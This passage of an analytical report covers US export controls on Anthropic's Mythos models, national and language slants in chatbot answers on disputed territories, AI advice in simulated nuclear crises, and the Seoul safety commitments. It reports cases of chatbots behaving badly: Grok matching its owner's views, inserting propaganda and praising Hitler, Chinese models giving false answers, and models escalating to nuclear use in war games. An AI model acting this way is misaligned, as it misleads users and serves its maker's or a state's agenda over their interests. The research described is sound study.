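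Japan's government had planned to use Anthropic's models in its cyber defences. After the order, it stepped up contacts with OpenAI and Google, *Nikkei* reported (The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*). Both companies are also American, so turning to them protected Japan against a quarrel between Washington and Anthropic, but not against a general American policy on foreign access.

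Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the administration had undermined its own plan to spread American AI around the world and encouraged governments that already wanted to build their own. Some members of European parliaments called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch". Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, defended the order in July, saying it was meant to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries (Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). But the order had also taken a defensive tool from organizations protecting that infrastructure, including ENISA.

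### 26 June to 1 July: access returns in stages

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and the two sides talked daily. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick told the company in writing that it could supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions on an attached list, including large companies and government agencies.

The letter made access depend on a user's employer rather than their nationality. Listed institutions could let their foreign employees use the model, and Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at a listed American bank but not at a French bank. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

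On the same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners that the government had vetted. This time the administration had asked for the restriction instead of ordering it, and OpenAI agreed. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed the limited release to pressure from the administration. Sam Altman wrote that "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI had watched a competitor lose its two best models overnight, so it had good reason to treat the request almost as an order. The episode also suggests that the June restrictions were more than a punishment for Anthropic, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and was still asked to limit its release.

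On Tuesday 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, including those on deemed exports. He wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", though no law required the department's approval (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government on access for international partners.

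### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, listed Anthropic's commitments under the deal. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

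Anthropic said it had trained an additional filter that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It promised to give officials early access to future models that advanced the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research.

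Anthropic also made a less noticed promise to give government partners its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. When it accused Chinese state hackers in November 2025, it chose the timing itself. Officials will now have advance notice of such a report and can argue for a delay, although the promise does not give them a right to block it.

Anthropic also wanted the rules written into law. It had argued on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts, and that this order did not meet that standard. In its later statement, the company asked for regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

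### Access since July

The administration chose a less open arrangement. On 2 June, the day of the Glasswing expansion, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. By early August officials had reportedly finished the detailed framework, which they kept secret. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argued that the framework was "voluntary" in name only. Companies that wanted early access as "trusted partners" could not find out how to qualify, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still could not establish whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

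On 1 September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). That month the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was at last testing Mythos 5, for defensive purposes only. ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1 and, according to an unnamed insider, neither did Britain's AI Security Institute, despite its early role in testing. By then the Glasswing programme had grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO.

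ENISA's three-month wait for access used up a quarter to a half of the head start that Anthropic had estimated in June. The agency was still behind when it got access, because the newest version had gone to others. The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that they expect to finish by the end of 2026. The platform would make it easier for developers to trust European testers with their models, but it cannot require American companies to share them.

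Ordinary customers abroad have had easier access to Fable, the version with strong safeguards, than to Mythos. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is on general sale through the company's own service and the main American cloud companies, and it costs less than Fable 5.1. So far, foreign institutions that want Mythos have to ask for it.

### Whose alliance policy?

For about two months, Anthropic appeared to run its own alliance policy. Finance ministers lobbied it, and it told the European Commission what it had decided. Its stated criteria concerned the harm an attack could do and did not mention alliances, but the foreign participants that became publicly known came from Britain, the EU, NATO and South Korea, all aligned with the United States. Its choices also affected relations between governments, and leaders at Évian soon discussed Anthropic's customer list over dinner.

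The record better fits the narrower view that Anthropic made alliance policy only where its home state had left a gap, which soon closed. The company had the most freedom in April, when Washington had not yet formed a view on who should get the model. Once the White House objected to the planned expansion, Anthropic submitted names for review. When it went beyond the approved list, officials began to consider export controls.

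The best evidence for this comes from the weeks after the order ended. From 30 June Anthropic needed no licence to give Mythos 5 to ENISA or anyone else in an allied country, but it still limited the model to approved American organisations and coordinated with the government about access for others. Some of ENISA's wait may have been due to its own negotiations with Anthropic over the terms of use, which had begun before the order. But Lutnick had kept the power to bring the controls back, and Anthropic was unlikely to risk that after losing its best products for more than two weeks.

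Anthropic still made some decisions itself. No law required it to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, and a developer less concerned about cyberattacks could have sold it to everybody, including governments hostile to the United States. Washington could restrict what Anthropic offered, but there is no sign that it told the company to admit a particular foreign partner. An allied agency that wants the most capable version therefore needs Anthropic to offer it and the administration not to object. ENISA had Anthropic's offer in May but did not meet both conditions until September.

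## What chatbots say about wars and disputed territory

The argument over Mythos was about who could use a model, but developers also shape what their models tell users, including about wars in which the developers' home states have taken sides. Diplomats argue over whether Russia "annexed" Crimea or Crimea "rejoined" Russia, because the verb commits a government to a position. A chatbot's answer needs a verb too, every time someone asks, in dozens of languages, and its developer may never have thought about which one it should use.

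### How a model acquires a position

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, much of it from the web, and the model learns which claims tend to appear in which language. Some of this text comes from state media, which ranges from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to government mouthpieces. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from web collections compiled for training language models. In English, a Russian outlet wrote that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula".

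State media supplied 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of the Uyghur ones. Among English state media pages, the share from outlets whose editorial line is controlled by a government rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The recent jump happened mainly because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages. A broadcaster that keeps its reporting from AI companies therefore leaves Russia's RT with a larger share of what remains.

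Human raters, or another model in their place, then compare the model's answers using the developer's instructions, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. If the instructions reward balance, the model learns to write that "both sides claim" something, sometimes even when one of the claims is false.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules behind this training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". One of its rules is "Assume an objective point of view", and another forbids helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. OpenAI ranks the rules and has its models follow the company's instructions first, then those of the business that built the product, then the user's. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the objectivity rule as "user-level",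 which means businesses and users can override it. A foreign ministry that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models could therefore tell it to defend the ministry's position on a border, as long as the instruction broke no higher-ranked rule.

Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models on first-person statements such as "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible". That statement also covers avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues where "reasonable people can disagree". In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks for balance but warns against false balance, and concedes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

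Neither company's rules specify whether the status of Crimea is a question on which reasonable people disagree. Even a chatbot that takes no position has to choose which facts to include. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called OpenAI naive or disingenuous for implying that "important context" could be separated from controversy.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so their answers depend partly on the sources they find. In July 2025 users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts when they asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should match its maker's views, and the company changed the model's instructions.

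Li and colleagues tested the effect of sources more systematically by giving four older models, including GPT-4o, articles to consult before answering 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. State media made the answers less accurate in 8 of 16 tests and more accurate in 2. Consulting Wikipedia improved accuracy in 7 of 8 tests, but the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia, so that result is close to circular. Answers in different languages diverged most when the model read only English-language state media from the country whose language was used in the question.

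Finally, a developer can add hidden instructions to every conversation or run a separate filter over the answers, and can vary both by country. In May 2025 Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the hidden instructions. A week later Donald Trump confronted South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, with similar allegations at the White House. Nothing connects the two events, but one employee's edit had caused a widely used chatbot to repeat one side's claims in an ongoing diplomatic dispute for a few hours.

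### Five answers about Crimea

Suppose a student in Nairobi asks a chatbot, "Is Crimea part of Russia?" The table shows five ways it could answer.

| Type of answer | Example | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's view | "No. It is Ukrainian territory under Russian occupation." | Ukraine |
| Russia's view | "Yes. Crimea joined Russia after a referendum in 2014." | Russia |
| Both sides | "Russia and Ukraine both claim Crimea." | Russia, because an annexation starts to look like an ordinary border dispute |
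| The United Nations | "In 2014 the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity." | Ukraine |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss this topic." | Whichever side the student has already heard from, and Russia as the power in possession |

A better answer distinguishes who controls a territory from who has the legal right to it. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, and most governments still regard it as Ukrainian. Both statements are true, but Moscow would object to the second, so an accurate answer may not be acceptable to both Russia and Ukraine.

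The same policy for chatbot answers can favour different sides in different disputes. On Taiwan, an answer that gives both sides helps Taipei, since Beijing holds that there is only one legitimate government. Citing the United Nations tends to help Beijing. Resolution 2758 of 1971 gave China's seat to the People's Republic without mentioning Taiwan, and Beijing says it settled the island's status, which the United States disputes. On Gaza, the General Assembly has repeatedly voted against Israel by large majorities. A chatbot that always deferred to the UN would tend to satisfy Kyiv, Beijing and the Palestinians, and annoy Moscow, Taipei and Israel.

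### Comparing models from different countries

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8% of the time. Chinese models also gave more answers that were completely wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

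The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence that the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious in general. The language of the question, Chinese or English, made less difference than the model's country of origin. However, the models date from 2023 and early 2025, and the study could not show that regulation caused the refusals.

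Liu, Yu and colleagues came closer to isolating political motives in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). They gave ten models identical requests for help with political activity, changing only whether it took place in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented country. The Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. They also refused to help organise people more often than they refused to write criticism, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found the same priority among China's internet censors, who tolerate some complaints but suppress anything that could bring a crowd together. General caution about politics would not explain why the models share this priority.

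The US government has tested Chinese models too. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Its test of political content used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that DeepSeek repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

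In a later test with more questions, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

The House of Representatives' committee on China alleged that DeepSeek "covertly manipulates" its answers to match party propaganda, as Chinese law requires (House China Select Committee). The difference between languages suggests a more domestic motive. A developer trying to persuade foreigners would slant its Spanish and Arabic answers the most, whereas one trying to satisfy a Chinese regulator would concentrate on Chinese. Kimi's results fit the regulatory motive much better. Still, a reader in Manila who asks in English about the South China Sea could receive one of the 5 or 7% of answers that are slanted.

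NIST's results call for some caution because the agency belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the DeepSeek evaluation by declaring that "American AI dominates". The agency counted Chinese government narratives but not American ones. It also seems to have lost interest in publishing on the subject, since its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost.

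In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues at Russian institutions gave models neutral descriptions of historical events along with conflicting American, British, Soviet and Chinese interpretations. The models favoured particular national accounts, and telling them to be unbiased had little effect. Their judgements sometimes changed when the researchers swapped the country labels, so the judgements depended partly on which country was named.

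### The language of the question

A single model can also give different answers in different languages. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced part of this effect to training data. In one large public training collection, 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese total, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share was 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The researchers then trained Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, further on this kind of material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons.

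Commercial models followed the same pattern. Nine annotators, who did not know which language each answer came from, judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models described a government more favourably in its country's main language where the press was less free, though this is only a correlation. The researchers acknowledged in Good Authority, a political science website, that none of their studies could prove the whole argument alone. The Llama experiment is the strongest evidence because it changed the training text and measured the result.

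*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how far GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with twenty paired statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. In each pair on Crimea, one statement based a claim to the peninsula on Russia's historical ties and the other on Ukraine's internationally recognised borders. The score is average agreement with the Russian statements minus average agreement with the Ukrainian ones, and ranges from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to +100 (entirely pro-Russian).

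Scores were pro-Ukrainian (negative) in every language, ranging from −70 in Ukrainian to −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Swedish scored −54, Russian −45 and Mandarin −43. Countries whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers had generally given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 among 41 donors) and viewed Russia less favourably (0.57 across 35 countries).

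Chupilkin suggests that both sides' wartime messaging may have reached the models through multilingual training text, though the study did not trace any of that messaging. Some of the pattern probably comes from poor comprehension. Little Sango text exists online, and a model that understands a statement poorly may give answers nearer the middle of the scale, which in this study looks like sympathy for Russia. Poor comprehension cannot explain the gap between Swedish and Mandarin, because all three models handle both languages well.

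Chatbots give Mandarin speakers a milder account of the invasion than Swedish speakers, which seems to be a side effect of training on what people have written in each language. Probably nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google chose this difference, but now that researchers have measured it, leaving it in place is a choice. Correcting it would also be a political act, since the developer would have to decide which language's account is right.

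### Planted propaganda

Some Russian influence operations appear to write for AI chatbots. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Kremlin claims in dozens of languages, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but attracted very few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no information in the rest.

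A study in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* later that year found a much lower rate. When four chatbots were asked about similar claims, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. NewsGuard had included leading questions and requests from users who wanted to spread the claim, which helps explain the gap. In the *Misinformation Review* study, references to Pravda sites appeared mostly on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had not covered. This suggests that planting articles works best for new rumours and poorly for questions such as the status of Crimea, which thousands of better sources cover.

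### Advice in a simulated crisis

Governments may also ask a model what to do about a war. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances for *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, a project of the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI. Swapping countries in the scenarios produced 66,473 questions for seven models. Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Meta's Llama advised escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended force in fewer than 17% of scenarios, according to WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*.

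The models often gave China and Russia less escalatory advice than they gave the United States and Britain. CSIS later added an eighth model, and all eight still recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France (CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*). If governments followed such advice, Western states would be quicker to fight than their rivals without anyone having chosen that outcome.

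A newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern. It put 151 nuclear scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, asking each version of each question five times. The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because they used different models and threatening or using nuclear weapons is a narrower measure than escalation in general. Together, though, they do not support a general claim that models are hawkish when advising Western countries.

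The developer's country did not explain the differences between models. The models most and least inclined toward nuclear options, Zhipu's GLM and Baidu's ERNIE, are both Chinese. Many answers also changed when a question was repeated. Models gave the same answer in all five attempts at an escalation question only 43% of the time, and for 24% of these questions the same model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others.

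The models were most consistent on whether a state without nuclear weapons should acquire them. At least 99% of every model's answers advised against it, including for states such as Ukraine, South Korea and Japan. Opposing the spread of nuclear weapons is the official policy of Washington and Beijing, and it protects the position of states that already have them. A Ukrainian official who consulted several models to get independent opinions would almost always get the same advice from each.

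In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear superpowers against each other in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then separately chose an action from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in every game with a deadline but rarely in games without one. Gemini deliberately launched an all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the simulation randomly made its chosen attack more severe.

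In Payne's simulations, no model picked one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. In the 2026 benchmark, by contrast, models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers about escalation. The format probably accounts for much of the difference. Payne's models were trying to win a long contest against an opponent that kept threatening them, and losing had no consequences for them. No humans played the same crises for comparison. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about what a model would advise a real president, but they do show that models that are restrained when answering single questions may not stay restrained in a long confrontation.

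Models assigned to represent a country can also caricature it. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) reports a test in which models voted as permanent members of the UN Security Council on 66 resolutions that had failed. Every model made France and Britain more supportive of the resolutions than they had been, and GPT-4o mini made China and Russia far more hostile to them. A planner who uses a model to predict an adversary's next move may therefore get a prediction based on the adversary's reputation rather than its actual behavior.

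### Governments that want different answers

China has the most detailed rules. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Besides passing the security assessment, companies must file their algorithms with the internet regulator, and 238 services did so in 2024. A technical standard from the same year requires developers to build a bank of questions that their models should refuse, and the models must refuse at least 95% of them. It also requires a second bank, including questions on Chinese history and politics, of which models must refuse fewer than 5%, so developers also have to train them to give approved answers.

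Officials enforce these rules. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the internet regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data and that other companies had improved their blocking of sensitive content. They also found that ChatGLM, released before the measures took effect, refused far less than the later Chinese models. Refusals on Chinese politics are therefore the clearest case of deliberate policy, although the state sets the policy and companies choose how to carry it out.

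A filter on DeepSeek's website affects only that site's users, but refusals trained into an open-weight model carry over to copies of it. Liu and colleagues found greater sensitivity about China even in open-weight models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered questions about Tiananmen Square. Most organisations that download a model are unlikely to retrain it this way.

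On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara ordered a block on about 50 of Grok's posts on X that had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Days earlier xAI had instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and in the same week the chatbot praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instruction for all users, probably more because of the worldwide outcry over the Hitler posts than because of the Turkish court's order.

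Other governments would rather have their own version of a chatbot from the start. In early 2026 Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would use the local dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI says that adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language and tone but not the facts, except where local law requires an omission. In that case, ChatGPT should tell the user that something is missing.

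Such a notice would be an improvement on the Chinese models that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist or changed the subject. But the legal exception could be very broad. Emirati law punishes criticism of the rulers and damage to the state's reputation, and could plausibly cover discussion of the country's role in Sudan's civil war. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to be accommodating, since G42 is its partner on a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi.

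The United States pressures AI companies through federal purchasing. In July 2025 Trump signed an order barring what it called "woke" AI from federal contracts and requiring "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". That October OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 questions drawn from American party platforms and "culturally salient issues", according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. Another version of the article criticized the company for never defining bias. For foreigners, the choice of questions is a bigger problem, because a model could score perfectly on American disputes over immigration and abortion and still slant its answers about Kashmir.

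### Do the answers change minds?

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, which Chupilkin cites, 10% of respondents said they had used a chatbot for news in the previous week. That is enough people for a consistent slant in chatbots' answers to matter, if readers absorb it.

Experiments show that models can change people's political views when instructed to persuade. In a study of almost 77,000 British adults, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a short conversation with a model instructed to persuade moved opinions more than a written message did. Li and colleagues report that other experiments have found that state media can improve foreigners' opinion of the government behind it. But a chatbot answering an ordinary question about Crimea has not been instructed to persuade anyone, and its user may never ask a second question. Chupilkin notes that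 nobody has established whether the differences between languages change beliefs about the war. A gap of 25 points between the Russian and Ukrainian scores measures a difference in the models' answers, not its effect on readers' opinions.

The behaviour of governments is also weak evidence. Beijing and Ankara clearly think that what chatbots write matters, but they have mainly acted against content that threatens or embarrasses them at home. It is much harder to find a government that has changed policy because of what a foreign chatbot told its citizens about a border. The effect is likely to be largest where people have few other sources, as Uyghur speakers do, and smallest where people have many newspapers and already hold strong opinions about the war.

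Officials are a smaller audience, but their decisions have more immediate consequences. The Pentagon has used Claude in military operations, and Jensen and colleagues warn that models that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal to war planners. Their list of future work includes testing this by comparing the decisions planners make in the same crisis with and without a model's advice.

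## The Seoul safety commitments and agreements with governments

AI companies have made public promises about their models, some of them to foreign governments. Training a chatbot to answer cautiously about Crimea involves no such promise, and the developer can change the answer at any time. The best known promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East accepted on 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul.

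### What the companies promised

Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It would check its models against these thresholds before release and, where appropriate, during training. It would explain how it planned to keep risks below them, for example by changing the model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights (the trained parameters) from theft. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)). They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish frameworks setting this out.

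Anthropic's framework, for example, sets a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, quotes it. A model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as science undergraduates, to make and use such weapons. Before releasing that model, Anthropic would need filters that block dangerous questions and stronger defences against theft. If users kept getting past the filters, it would have to hold the model back.

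### How the commitments differ from a treaty

Only companies made promises in the Seoul commitments. Britain and South Korea, which organised the summit, announced them but took on no obligations in return. States that sign a treaty owe its obligations to one another, but the Seoul text does not specify to whom the companies owe theirs.

A breach of the Seoul commitments would be hard to prove because each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. The only breach outsiders can easily spot is a failure to publish a framework. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors check a country's nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council. A state leaving the treaty must give three months' notice. A company that breaks the Seoul commitments faces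 only criticism, and it may change its approach at any time if it publicly explains why.

The commitments also give a special role to each company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it is headquartered. Companies should consult their home governments on thresholds where appropriate, and share details too sensitive to publish with them or with other trusted bodies. OpenAI would therefore normally deal with the US government and the Chinese developer Zhipu with the Chinese government, and neither had to show anything confidential to the British or South Korean governments. On sensitive matters, the commitments work more like parallel arrangements between companies and their own states than like an international agreement.

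Few supporters thought the commitments were enough. Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian AI researcher, welcomed them but said regulation would have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, then an adviser to xAI, hoped they would prepare the way for national laws (UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*).

### Signatories from rival blocs

On the second day of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, but China did not join them, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The Chinese company Zhipu nevertheless signed the company commitments alongside Amazon, Google and Microsoft. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, also signed, as did the country's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body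 that was counted as a company.

Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. Singer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. He thought their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest.

Signing the commitments did little to improve Zhipu's standing with the US government. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on its export blacklist, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military. Three weeks later, the UK government added more organisations to the list of signatories. METR's records show four late signatories, the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax, which brought the total to 20, three of them Chinese.

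### China's own commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the work.

Singer compared the two texts and concluded from their shared wording that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese ones. In both, companies promise to attack their own models to find dangerous flaws (red-teaming), to disclose what the models can and cannot do, and to make people inside the company responsible for safety. The Chinese text goes further on protecting data and infrastructure, and has a line on the safety of open-source models, in which Chinese developers are especially competitive. But it does not focus, as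 the Seoul text does, on red lines or what a company must do after crossing one. Singer suggested that Beijing was trying to encourage its technology companies after an earlier crackdown, and that red lines could have looked too restrictive.

The Chinese commitments may still have more force at home. Pledges that the same alliance prepared in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company that ignores a fairly weak promise could therefore face regulatory action later, while an American company that ignores a stronger one may face only bad press.

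The companies restated the commitments at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on the most severe risks. DeepSeek did not take part, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

### How many companies kept their promises

Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework by the Paris summit, although xAI's was only a draft. Six of the ten, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, did so in the week or so before the summit opened, so the deadline seems to have prompted companies that were willing but slow. It did not have that effect on the other six signatories. IBM summarised its existing practices, Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu published nothing that METR counted.

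In December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, up from ten after Magic and Nvidia published theirs. None of the three Chinese signatories had. Zhipu and Mistral still had not by June 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But Zhipu's chief executive was the only one among the index's nine companies to have signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute, an American non-profit, campaigns for that prohibition, so it is not neutral about safety policy, but anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

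A published framework may also leave out the most important promise. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, did all three. By this count, fewer than a third of the signatories had written down the substance of their Seoul promises.

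*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the same 12 frameworks more strictly, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the frameworks would have scored only 52%.

An earlier set of promises gives a rough idea of what to expect from the Seoul commitments. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including on outside testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on them. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 52%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

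The researchers scored what companies had disclosed publicly, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft, so the scores are better evidence about accountability than about security. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their public commitments, in a form that others can verify.

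### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, the day Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his ultimatum over military use, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without that promise.

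The reasons Anthropic (2026) gave were unrelated to the Pentagon. It said its thresholds had proved vague in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available before the trials finished. US policy had meanwhile shifted from safety rules towards competitiveness. The higher levels of Anthropic's policy also called for safeguards that one company might be unable to provide alone. RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

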